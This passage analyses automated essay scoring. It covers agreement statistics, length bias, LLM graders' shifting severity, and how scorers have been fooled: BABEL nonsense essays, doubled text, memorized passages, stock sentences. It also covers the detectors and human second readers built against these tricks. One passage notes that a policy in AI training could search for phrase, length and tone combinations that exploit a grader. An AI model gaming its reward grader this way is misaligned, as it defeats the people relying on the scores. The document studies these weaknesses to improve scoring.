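In sets 1, 7 and 8 of the demonstration, the official score was roughly the sum of the two readers' scores, so Uto's method should apply. By that method, a machine as good as one reader would reach .78, .78 and .70. The median vendor reached .78, .77 and .68. The comparison is approximate because Uto used the released essays and the vendors were tested on a separate set. The vendors' lead over the readers in these sets disappears, but the median vendor still comes out about as accurate as a single reader.

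Set 2 allows a direct comparison because its official score was the first reader's. The second reader's agreement with that score was .80 for content and style and .76 for conventions, and no vendor got above .74 on either.

Perelman also objected that five of the eight sets consisted of responses averaging 99 to 173 words, which are closer to paragraphs than essays. Under the rubrics for four of those sets, scorers judged only whether students had understood a reading passage. Shermis and Hamner also reported no tests of statistical significance, although comparing nine vendors on several statistics gave the machines many chances to do well by luck.

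Shermis later conceded to Inside Higher Ed that he had not run a regression analysis, and said this was one of the conditions he had accepted to test the vendors' software. He added that others could analyze the results further, and that his critics were "a little bit short" on research of their own. Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang of ETS, which sells e-rater, published a further analysis in 2016. Perelman's later summary, *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, cites it as refuting the claim that the machines had matched human reliability.

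Current scorers do better on some of these essays. Uto cites a neural scorer that averages .82 on ASAP, slightly above the .81 expected of a machine as good as one reader, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners whose graders agreed much less, another neural scorer averaged .69, while a single reader would be expected to average .58.

### When human scores follow length

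Better prediction of human scores is an improvement only to the extent that the human scores are right. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* argues that on typical writing tests, human scores depend far too much on length. It uses data from College Board reports, another researcher's study and his own tests at MIT. When students had 25 minutes to write, length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance in human scores. The share was about 20% with an hour and 10% or less with 72 hours. In a study of untimed psychology essays with a word limit, it was 1.7%.

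Perelman's explanation is that students who must write immediately on a topic they may never have considered have little to offer except words. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the time allowed, because the tests also differed in their students, questions and graders, and a word limit leaves length less room to vary.

Skilled students may write more in 25 minutes, so the figures also don't show that graders reward length itself. A machine fitted to the scores will use length either way. Perelman cites a 2008 finding by two ETS researchers, Yigal Attali and Donald Powers, that word count could replace e-rater's measures of organization and development.

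A program that only counted words could pass the usual thresholds. Suppose length accounts for half of the variance in human scores, the middle of Perelman's range for 25-minute essays. Length then correlates .71 with the scores. If the program rescaled its word counts to the human mean and standard deviation, its QWK would also be about .71. It would pass the first and third thresholds, and it would pass the second if two human readers agreed at .75. Attali and Burstein called this kind of system invalid.

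If graders do give undeserved credit for length, a machine can agree with them more closely by copying the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human scores are the sum of three independent parts: true quality (variance 1), undeserved credit for length (variance 0.25), and random error (variance 0.25). A machine that measured quality perfectly would correlate .82 with the human scores, while one that also reproduced the undeserved credit would correlate .91. A researcher who chose between them by agreement would pick the worse one.

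Averaging the scores of more graders doesn't remove a mistake they all make. Uto acknowledges that shared biases would make the ceiling for an ideal scorer lower than the formula gives. The measure that Casabianca and colleagues studied as an alternative to QWK doesn't correct for shared biases either. It estimates how well a machine predicts the average score that human raters would give, and that average includes any bias common to all the raters.

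### Language models as graders

Language models that grade from a rubric can be biased even without being fitted to human scores, and two studies from 2026 suggest that agreement statistics are not a good way to find these biases.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four companies grade 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and the other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP. Each model graded each essay at least three times, except that one model became unavailable before the English part. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data.

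On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, from .47 to .56, but they differed greatly in severity. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, .53, but Maverick's scores averaged 149 points higher than Sonnet's. QWK, which ranged from .18 to .38, partly reflects these differences in severity but doesn't separate them from other kinds of disagreement.

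The human scores for these essays came from commercial or public correction websites, with no record of who graded what, so it is uncertain which models were too severe in absolute terms. The differences between models don't depend on the human scores. On the ASAP essays, two trained readers' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The models' order of severity in English also changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the rubric.

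The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models, four of them successive versions in one product line. Severity shifted in all five:

| Change | Shift in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two tests would see scores fall by 133 points with no change in the writing. QWK moved in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave it unchanged. A drop in QWK can therefore signal a shift, but regrading a fixed set of essays is more informative because it also shows the shift's direction and size. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts.

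Severity is fairly easy to correct. Subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, lowered the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the models also ranked the essays differently from the human scores. At a pass mark of 600, one severe model, Nova Lite, failed essays with passing human scores in 56% of all cases. Correction cut this to 10%, but the model then passed essays with failing human scores in 16% of cases. Averaging repeated grades from the same model made the scores more stable but no closer to the human ones.

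A grader's overall severity would matter less in AI training than it does in a school. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used compares outputs for the same prompt, so subtracting 100 points from every score would change nothing. A grader's particular preferences would still affect the comparison. In Sunkavalli's data, 14% of the variance in scores came from individual models favoring individual essays more than the other models did, after accounting for differences in severity. Some of that variance could reflect good judgment, but a weakness that a policy could exploit would also show up there.

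*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) examined what language models favor when they grade. Six models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, graded two sets of ASAP essays and a set by university students learning English. On ASAP, every model's QWK with human scores was below .30, while QWK between two humans was .72. One model's scores had a correlation of .57 with the human scores on the first set, so its QWK was low partly because its scores differed from the human scores in level or spread.

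The models tended to give short, undeveloped essays higher scores than humans did. They gave long, well-developed essays lower scores than humans did when the essays had small errors in spelling or punctuation. A grammar checker could find errors in every one of the essays that humans scored highest, so the human graders had evidently forgiven them.

These models seem to have given less weight to length and more to correctness than the human graders did. Whether that makes them worse graders depends on why the humans preferred longer essays, which QWK doesn't take into account. If the longer essays made fuller arguments, the models missed something important, but if the humans were rewarding length itself, some of the disagreement counts in the models' favor.

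The models also explained their scores, giving more praise and less criticism to essays with higher scores. The explanations were therefore consistent with the scores, but the models could still have praised the wrong things.

Newer models may agree with humans more closely, though Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next in either model family. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) found a similar lag in short-answer scoring. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored the same ten questions, and used a statistical model to separate the effects of the question, the type of model and the study. Agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions, and lower for GPT-type models, which learn by predicting the next word, than for models that learn by filling in gaps using the text on both sides. Hardy advises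 against relying on the exact size of these differences.

Hardy also found that agreement between human graders on a question did not predict how well the models would score it. Some of the questions that humans scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models. A testing company therefore can't assume that a model will score a question well because human graders agree on it. Published results may also be too favorable, because many researchers who studied these ten questions left out QWK or reported only some of the questions, and Hardy suspects that they were hiding poor results.

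### Essays written to raise the score

The ASAP essays, like the "good-faith" essays on which Page's group tested PEG, came from students who were not writing for a machine. High agreement on such essays is good evidence that a machine will agree with human graders on other essays written in the same way, but it is little evidence of how the machine will grade students who know that a machine is grading them.

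An agreement study can easily miss a serious weakness in a scoring machine, because the weakness lowers agreement only as much as students in the sample exploit it. As a rough calculation, suppose human and machine scores have a QWK of .80 and both have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Suppose also that some trick adds two points to the machine's score without affecting human graders, and that the students who use it are otherwise typical. If 1% of students use the trick, QWK falls only to .79. If half use it, QWK falls to about .50.

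A company that tests its scorer before introducing it will be in the first situation, or will have no such essays. By the time the trick has spread, the machine may have replaced most of the human graders, leaving few human scores for comparison. Powers and colleagues recommended studying which kinds of essay systems like e-rater overrate. They also noted that using a single scoring model for all prompts, which had worked better than they expected, could make it easier to coach students to game the machine's scoring.

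## How essay scorers have been fooled, and the countermeasures

Ordinary essays contain few attempts to game a scorer, so researchers have had to make their own. They have invited experts to write essays meant to fool the scorer, generated essays by computer and altered students' essays in bulk. The results depend heavily on what the attacker knew and how far the essays departed from normal writing.

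### Experts against e-rater

ETS ran one of the earliest tests. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, told experts in writing, language technology and related fields how e-rater worked, and asked them to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers graded the same essays for comparison. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, report that 26 of the 30 attempts to get too high a score succeeded, but only 10 of the 24 attempts to get too low a score did.

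Some of these successes would have happened without any tricks. In the same team's earlier GRE study, e-rater and a reader gave different scores to 52% of ordinary essays. If e-rater gave the higher score in half of those cases, about 26% of ordinary essays would have counted as successes in each direction. The experts got e-rater to score too high 87% of the time, which is far above that rate. They got it to score too low 42% of the time, but with only 24 essays, the difference from 26% could be luck.

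Adding the features a scoring program counts is probably easier than writing well without them. Length is one such feature, and good writing can be short. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that Mark Shermis ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scorers, which gave it only 2s and 3s.

The experts were especially successful at fooling the program when they repeated the same set of paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a slightly reworded first sentence. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, add that varied sentence structure, sophisticated vocabulary and transition words also fooled it.

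ETS responded with flags, which are automatic checks for unusual essays. Later versions of e-rater flag essays with repeated paragraphs and send them to human readers instead of scoring them. This works because good writers don't repeat whole paragraphs. A flag for transitions and sophisticated words would catch many honest essays, since good writers use both.

In 2014, Isaac Bejar and colleagues at ETS tested the vocabulary trick separately by replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a student with a memorized list might. Cahill and colleagues report that e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only 10 words. The result is reassuring about students who swap in a few words, but it is weak evidence about essays made up mostly of such words.

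### Nonsense from the BABEL generator

Defenders of automated scoring had long said that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. In 2014, Perelman and the undergraduates Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman challenged this claim by building a program less intelligent than any student, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL). It takes one to three keywords and produces nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

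The team designed the generator around ETS's published description of e-rater's features, without having its code. The work took four weeks, with one meeting a week. They could check the results on an ETS practice website for the GRE, which returned e-rater scores for a fee.

Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists 38 essays scored on the six-point scale, of which sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. The website's comments on top-scoring essays included "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". Another essay received a 0, but only because its 1,071 words were too many for e-rater to score. The accompanying message included this reason, so anyone trying again would know to submit a shorter essay.

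These essays also give unusually clear evidence about how length affects scores, because the longer ones did not reflect more writing skill. The team made the longest by mixing the paragraphs of two essays generated from the same keywords. Of the 21 essays with at least 950 words, 14 received a 6, compared with only 2 of the 17 shorter ones. The four shortest essays were the only ones to receive a 4.

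Perelman reports that the generator's essays also received high scores from three scorers other than e-rater, so the weakness they exploited was not unique to e-rater. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that one BABEL essay received 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutorial program. Perelman's three did not include Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. A Pearson vice president had earlier refused to give Perelman access, saying that Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". Outsiders can test a commercial scorer only if the company allows it or sells scores to the public.

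No human readers graded the 38 essays, but Cahill and colleagues call BABEL's output complete nonsense and agree that e-rater scored it far higher than a human would.

### The detector

Cahill and colleagues tried to detect such essays automatically. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks on three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave lower scores on three of the tasks. Scores on the other two changed little or not at all.

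The detector is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are the features that e-rater already computes. The researchers trained it on 165,070 essays. About half came from BABEL, and the rest were student essays chosen to have similar e-rater scores. They then tested it on another 41,260 essays, and it classified all of them correctly.

E-rater's measure of rare vocabulary would almost have been enough on its own to tell the BABEL essays from the student essays, because the two groups did not overlap on it in any of the five tasks. E-rater computed this measure for every BABEL essay and still gave high scores, because a weighted sum counts an extreme amount of rare vocabulary as extremely good vocabulary. The classifier could learn that student essays never contain that much rare vocabulary.

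The detector also had to avoid flagging real students' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from actual tests, and it flagged 90, or about 1 in 4,800. Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable or given them a 0, given 31 a 1, and given one a 2. All 90 were still probably false alarms, since a test taker would have no way to run BABEL. But a false alarm does little harm, because the essay goes to another human reader.

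One flagged essay summarized a text about flatworms and referred to the "perusing" section where a student would normally write "reading". It reads as if someone had replaced ordinary words with synonyms, so the detector may also catch a few essays that BABEL didn't generate.

The researchers also tried a more general approach, based on whether the words in an essay belong together. Like latent semantic analysis, their method represents each word as a vector $\mathbf{v}$. It then averages the similarity over all pairs of the essay's $n$ content words:

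$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

For opinion essays on a test of English proficiency, average cohesion was .132 for students and .093 for BABEL's nonsense essays, with almost no overlap. For summaries of source material on the same test, the averages were .103 and .093, with a lot of overlap, so a cutoff that caught most of the nonsense would also catch many students' summaries. The formula also ignores word order, so shuffling all the words in a good essay would leave its cohesion exactly the same.

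### Does the detector repair the scorer?

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because nobody can run BABEL in a test center. BABEL's purpose was to expose what e-rater rewards. Students can still memorize rare words and inflate their sentences, and Perelman argues that test-preparation companies already teach them to. He thinks the detector would almost certainly miss those essays and therefore served mainly as public relations.

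Perelman is right that the detector does not repair the scorer, because it keeps BABEL essays away from e-rater without changing what e-rater gives credit for. The new features in the 2016 version of e-rater did change what it gives credit for, so they are better evidence of a repair, but the improvement was modest. That version still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the BABEL essays written for what was probably a test for prospective teachers, and to almost all of the summaries.

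A detector trained on extreme cases can also miss less extreme ones. The training data contained only BABEL essays and honest essays, so the classifier could put the boundary almost anywhere between them without making a mistake. An essay by a student who had memorized 20 words would probably be classified as honest. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to identify, but doubt that these would fool e-rater as effectively.

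That doubt points to a weakness in Perelman's argument. The BABEL essays show that e-rater can give top scores to meaningless text, but not that a student could exploit this in 30 minutes. Most of the essays that received a 6 were about twice as long as a typical GRE essay. The five BABEL essays with fewer than 600 words received four 4s and a 5, which is still far too generous for nonsense. But a capable student wouldn't gain anything by copying BABEL at that length, and in the synonym experiment, using only a few synonyms usually didn't change the score.

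So each side was right about an extreme case, but neither measured how much coaching raises a student's score. A fair test would coach one group of students in these tricks, then compare their machine and human scores with those of an uncoached group.

### Memorized essays

The best evidence on coaching comes from an unintended discrepancy. ETS researchers compared e-rater with human readers on GRE essays from different countries. Average scores were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater gave essays from mainland China scores about 0.6 standard deviations higher than human readers did.

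Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali suggested in 2012 that coaching schools might explain why e-rater scored some essays higher than human readers did. These schools have students memorize long passages to reproduce in the test. A human reader who recognizes such a passage as somewhat off topic may give it a low score, while e-rater gives credit for its grammar and structure.

Perelman suggests that another cause may be that e-rater was too lenient about Mandarin speakers' grammar. Programs of this kind miss many errors with articles such as "the", and Mandarin speakers often make these errors. But the researchers did not find the same discrepancy for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin. Language alone can't explain it, unless the two groups of test takers differed a lot in their English.

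A follow-up study found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. The findings on length and content fit the coaching explanation, and the leniency on grammar fits Perelman's. The evidence for coaching is suggestive, but it comes from real test takers with a lot at stake, unlike the essays written by experts or generated by BABEL.

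For some GRE questions, ETS also introduced variants that ask about one specific aspect of the topic, so a prepared essay is less likely to fit. Memorizing essays therefore helps less, whether a human or a machine grades them.

Human readers who see many essays together have an advantage in spotting templates. In 1983, Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which the paragraphs used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order. None of those words is suspicious by itself, so a program that scores each essay separately can't find the pattern, but one that compares essays could.

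### Essays written by AI

E-rater also overrates text written by language models, even though nobody designed that text to exploit it. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 200 essays each in response to two GRE questions. The models received the question and a request for about 500 words. E-rater scored the essays, and so did expert readers who did not know that a machine had written any of them. The table gives the average scores for five of the models.

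| Model | Human readers | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave essays from all ten models higher average scores than the readers did. The gap was largest for the original Llama, whose essays were the weakest. Readers gave 78% of them a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. All ten models are long out of date. Readers would probably give a current model higher scores, which would leave less room for e-rater to overrate it.

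Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, attributes the difference to e-rater's training on human essays, in which accurate grammar and clear organization usually came with good reasoning. Language models can produce that grammar and organization without the reasoning. Hao, a research director at ETS, adds that this does not mean e-rater is flawed, since generative AI has changed the assumptions behind it.

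That defense is fair to e-rater's designers, who could not have fitted the scorer to essays that did not yet exist. But they had always relied on correlations that a new kind of writer could break, and students with memorized passages may have broken them years earlier. Hao recommends substantial changes, with future scorers giving more weight to reasoning, evidence and depth of analysis, and less to language features that AI can easily improve.

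For tests that forbid AI, Hao also recommends screening essays for AI-generated text. Detectors can identify essays from a range of models with high accuracy, but they need continual updates as new models appear. Forbidden AI use is most serious in homework and other unsupervised writing, since a test center can block access to AI tools.

### Doubled text and two newer scorers

Neural scorers still had these problems. In 2020, Anubha Kabra and colleagues tested several with altered essays. Replacing up to a quarter of an essay with unrelated content did not lower the scores, and adding irrelevant content raised them on average.

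The old trick of repeating text also still worked. Ravindran and Choi (2025) pasted a second copy of each essay below the first and graded the result with DeBERTa, a transformer they had fine-tuned on graded essays. Walsh and Ivan report that scores rose by an average of 0.93, nearly a full point on a scale from 1 to 6.

Walsh and Ivan also doubled the text of 545 answers to their test of personal and professional skills. Their hybrid scorer, in which a language model checks for certain behaviors and a regression combines the results, gave the doubled answers lower scores than the originals. The table shows this and some of their other changes, with scores from 1 to 5.

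| Change to the answers | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| More complex wording, same meaning | 49 | 3.22 |
| Moved to another question about the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
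| Moved to a question about a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

Doubling lowered scores by 0.24 standard deviations, and the stock sentence raised them by 0.16. The stock sentence also narrowed the spread of scores from 1.17 to 1.02, while the two kinds of filler above it in the table hardly changed the spread. This suggests that the sentence helped weak answers more than strong ones, so a student with little to say would have more reason to memorize it than the average gain implies.

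Walsh and Ivan moved some answers to other questions, which approximates a student reciting a prepared response. The moved answers that still addressed the right skill kept almost two-thirds of their points above the minimum. No human readers scored any of the altered answers, so it is unclear how much of this credit a person would also have given.

DeBERTa could have learned to reward length directly from the grades, if longer essays had better ones. The hybrid's regression, however, takes only the language model's judgments as input, and repeating an answer adds no new behaviors. The lower scores may mean that the language model rated the repetitive answers as less clear.

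However, the two scorers differed in more than their design. Ravindran and Choi's scorer graded essays for writing quality, while the hybrid graded answers of about 54 words and was meant to ignore writing quality. Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that a different language-model scorer might do worse. Both work for the company that runs the test, so an outside replication would be useful.

In an earlier study in 2014, Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman tested three open-source scorers for short answers by lengthening the answers and adding words from the question and general academic vocabulary. According to Cahill and colleagues, the effects varied greatly between scorers, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could have estimated them from the scorers' designs alone.

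### Why passing a list of tests is not enough

Walsh and Ivan tried one stock sentence, and it raised scores slightly. Someone who wanted a high score would try many and keep the ones that worked. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 stock sentences change the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A researcher who tests one at random will usually find an effect of less than 0.2 points and may conclude that the scorer is robust. But the best of the 1,000 would raise the score by about 0.3 points, and the best five together would raise it by about 1.4 if their effects add up.

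An attacker needs scores for thousands of texts to find those five. A student can't get that many, but a policy in training gets a score for everything it writes. Its search also isn't limited to a list someone has written down. It can combine a phrase with a certain length and tone, each of which might have looked harmless when tested separately.

The hybrid's low score for doubled text is therefore good evidence that doubling doesn't work on it, but only weak evidence about other tricks. Even deliberate hardening tends to protect a model only against specific kinds of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports on scoring models trained to resist small changes to a text, such as swapped words. This training did not reliably protect them from inserted content, and for one type of model, more resistance to small changes sometimes came with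 less resistance to inserted content.

### Flags and second readers

Testing companies back up the scorer with other defenses, the simplest of which are rules for rejecting odd essays. MY Access!'s *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio* (2026) explains that the program will not score an essay with fewer than 50 words or fewer than three punctuated sentences. One sample essay is a sincere answer about homework with too few punctuated sentences. Such a rule makes a struggling writer revise and resubmit, but it would not have stopped BABEL.

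ETS flags a longer list of problems, including excessive repetition, copying from the question, and structures that the program can't analyze. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some of e-rater's flags were more consistent than others at picking out essays that the machine and human readers would score differently. Pearson's scorer looks for statistically unusual essays and can apply a stricter standard on high-stakes tests than in practice exercises.

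Both kinds of flag work best against crude gaming, since a milder version of the same trick may not trigger them. Flags that students can see also reveal information, as the message about the word limit did.

Texas sends essays to human graders when the engine has low confidence in its score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that the engine did poorly on these essays, so the confidence measure was picking out difficult cases. This is useful for honest essays, but a good trick makes an essay look like a typical high-scoring one, and an engine might be quite confident in the score it gives.

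Having a person read every essay is a stronger defense, but how strong depends on how the testing company combines the human and machine scores. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) discusses using e-rater to check a human reader. Wendler and Bridgeman describe how the GRE did this in 2014. If e-rater and the reader agreed, the reader's score stood. If they disagreed, a second person read the essay and the final score was the average of the two human scores, with another reading if those were more than a point apart. According to Perelman, ETS's website described a different rule in 2020. If e-rater and the reader closely agreed, the final score was the average of their two scores, so e-rater directly affected the result.

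Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and e-rater gives it that score. Human readers give it a 3 in 60% of readings, a 2 in 20% and a 4 in 20%. The student then finds a trick that raises e-rater's score to 4 without changing how human readers score the essay.

- If e-rater is the only grader, the student gains a full point.
- If the rule is to average scores that are within a point of each other, and to call a second reader otherwise, the expected gain is 0.4 points.
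- If e-rater only checks the human reader, and any disagreement brings in a second reader, the expected gain is 0.1 points.

The last gain comes from lenient first readers. The trick brings e-rater's score into agreement with such a reader's 4, so the 4 stands. Without the trick, the two scores would disagree and the essay would get a second reading, which would usually lower the score.

A bigger trick that raised e-rater's score to 6 would gain the student nothing under either of the rules with a human reader, because the two scores would never be within a point of each other and a second person would read every such essay. Adjudication is therefore very good at stopping nonsense like BABEL's but less good at stopping modest padding. A BABEL detector adds the most where no person reads the essay, such as on a practice website. Cahill and colleagues suggest that such a site could report a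 0.

A second reader helps only if the same thing doesn't fool them too. Human graders may also give undeserved credit for length, and then their scores will match the machine's and no one will recheck the essay. Averaging human and machine scores is also expensive because a person still has to read every essay, and avoiding that is much of the reason for buying a scorer.

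## One overall grade or a grade for each criterion

A testing company can also try to limit gaming by asking its graders to score each criterion separately. If a student memorizes a list of rare words, the vocabulary score should then rise while the argument score stays the same. Writing teachers debated splitting grades this way before computers graded essays, and the same choice now arises with language models.

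### How people grade essays

In holistic scoring, a reader gives an essay one grade for its overall quality. Before scoring begins, the organizers choose anchor papers, sample essays that illustrate the points on the scale. The readers grade practice essays and discuss their differences until they apply the scale in much the same way. They read each essay as a whole, without counting errors. Usually two people grade it independently, and a more experienced reader steps in if their grades are more than a point apart. The College of the University of Chicago had a system like this by 1943.

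In analytic scoring, the reader grades each criterion, and a formula combines the grades. Paul Diederich, who had run the Chicago examination, later devised a well-known 50-point analytic scale. Ideas and organization were worth 10 points each, and wording, flavor, usage, punctuation, spelling and handwriting were worth 5 each, so handwriting could earn half as many points as ideas.

Many programs combine the two methods by giving raters a rubric with several criteria but asking for only one grade. Training matters with either method. Duolingo (2025), whose online English test many universities accept, requires its human raters to have taught English to adults for at least five years and to pass a certification test. It also keeps checking how severely and consistently they grade.

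### What each method gives up

Holistic scoring is faster, and it lets readers judge how the parts of an essay work together. A digression might ruin one argument and make another more persuasive, which is hard to record under "organization". But a student can't tell from a grade of 3 whether the ideas or the sentences need work. In 1973–74, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress added scores for specific traits to its holistic ones to get more diagnostic information.

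A single grade also hides what the reader cared about. In 1961, Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton of ETS published a study in which 53 readers, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, sorted 300 student essays into nine grades without being given any criteria. They gave 94% of the essays at least seven of the nine grades, and the median correlation between two readers' grades was .31. The readers fell into five groups, each responding most strongly to a different quality: ideas, organization, style, mechanics or wording.

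Using more readers makes the average grade steadier. If two readers' grades correlate at .31, the average of five readers' grades should correlate at about .69 with the average of another five. But that average reflects the priorities of whichever readers took part, and nobody has decided what those priorities should be.

Analytic scoring lets a school make that decision by setting the weights. It also makes readers consider qualities they might otherwise neglect. However, it takes longer, and any short list of criteria leaves some out. When researchers asked one group of college writing teachers for theirs, the teachers named 124.

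The qualities chosen as criteria may also be the ones that are easiest to define and check. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, by Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, reviewed 46 studies and classified 82 scoring criteria. Although the studies were about argumentative essays, most of the criteria concerned language and rhetoric, and few concerned the strength of the reasoning or how the writer dealt with opposing views. Under criteria like these, a fluent but poorly reasoned essay can earn most of the points.

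Separate scores are also somewhat less reliable than an overall grade. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used an archive of 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, that 80 trained raters had each graded in full. The raters gave each essay an overall grade and then scored it on ten criteria. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was .30 for the overall grade. For the criteria, it ranged from .17 for how involved the writer seemed to .28 for accuracy. Agreement was much higher among the 12 raters who passed a consistency check on every scale, at .58 for the overall grade and .41 to .54 for the criteria.

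The advantage for holistic scoring is modest, and it comes from comparing an overall grade with individual criteria. The sum of ten criterion scores might be more reliable than any one of them.

### Halo

The main statistical objection to analytic scoring is halo, the tendency of a grader's overall impression to make the scores for separate criteria more alike. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920. A reader who likes an essay may give it high marks for everything, even for qualities it lacks.

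Suppose that a grader's score for each criterion depends 80% on the essay's overall quality, taken as the average of five criteria, and only 20% on the criterion itself:

$$\text{score}_c = 0.8 \times \text{overall} + 0.2 \times \text{quality}_c$$

An essay with excellent ideas and terrible spelling would get the following scores:

| Criterion | Actual quality | Score with halo | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
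| Ideas | 5 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Organization | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Vocabulary | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Grammar | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Spelling | 1 | 2.6 | 3 |

The student receives five scores, but they contain no more information than a single 3. Even without rounding, this grader's scores for any two criteria would correlate at .83 in a group of students whose five skills varied equally and were unrelated.

Halo can also make improvement on one criterion raise the score for another. If the student uses a spellchecker and the spelling score goes from 1 to 5, overall quality rises from 3 to 3.8. The score for ideas then rises from 3.4 to about 4.0, although the ideas haven't changed.

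A school can't fully correct for this by changing the weights. Suppose it wants to reward thinking, so it gives ideas 60% of the weight and each of the other criteria 10%. Most of every score comes from the same overall impression, so the actual weight on ideas is only

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.28$$

and the actual weight on spelling is 18% instead of 10%. The control that analytic scoring promises therefore depends on how well the grader separates the criteria.

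Halo is difficult to measure because real skills also go together. Students who reason well often have large vocabularies, so criterion scores should correlate somewhat even if the grader is perfect. In the archive that Bannò and colleagues analyzed, the overall grade correlated .99 with complexity of language, .98 with logic and .98 with willingness to communicate, after they averaged the 12 consistent raters' scores and corrected for severity. Real correlations between skills probably explain part of this, but the procedure may have added halo, since the raters had already committed to an overall grade when they scored the criteria.

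With correlations this high, an overall grade can serve as a criterion score. A single rater's overall grade correlated .76 with the reference score for complexity, compared with .74 for the rater's own complexity score. The difference was larger for GPT-4.1, at .93 and .85. Two smaller language models did slightly better when asked to score complexity directly. But reporting GPT-4.1's .85 as evidence that it could assess complexity would be misleading, because its overall grade correlated more strongly with the reference score for complexity.

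Bannò and colleagues therefore tested whether graders could identify which aspects of an essay were unusually good or bad compared with the rest of it. They put all the criteria on a common scale and subtracted each score from the essay's average. A gap of at least one standard deviation counted as a weakness or a strength. They measured detection on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing scores about 12, with extra weight on avoiding false alarms.

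| Grader | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 31 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28 | 32 |

All four graders did much better than guessing, so their criterion scores contain some information beyond the overall grade. But they were far from perfect, and the human result is slightly inflated because the rater's own scores helped set the reference. A student would have good reason to doubt a profile of criterion scores from one such grader.

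### Language models with a rubric

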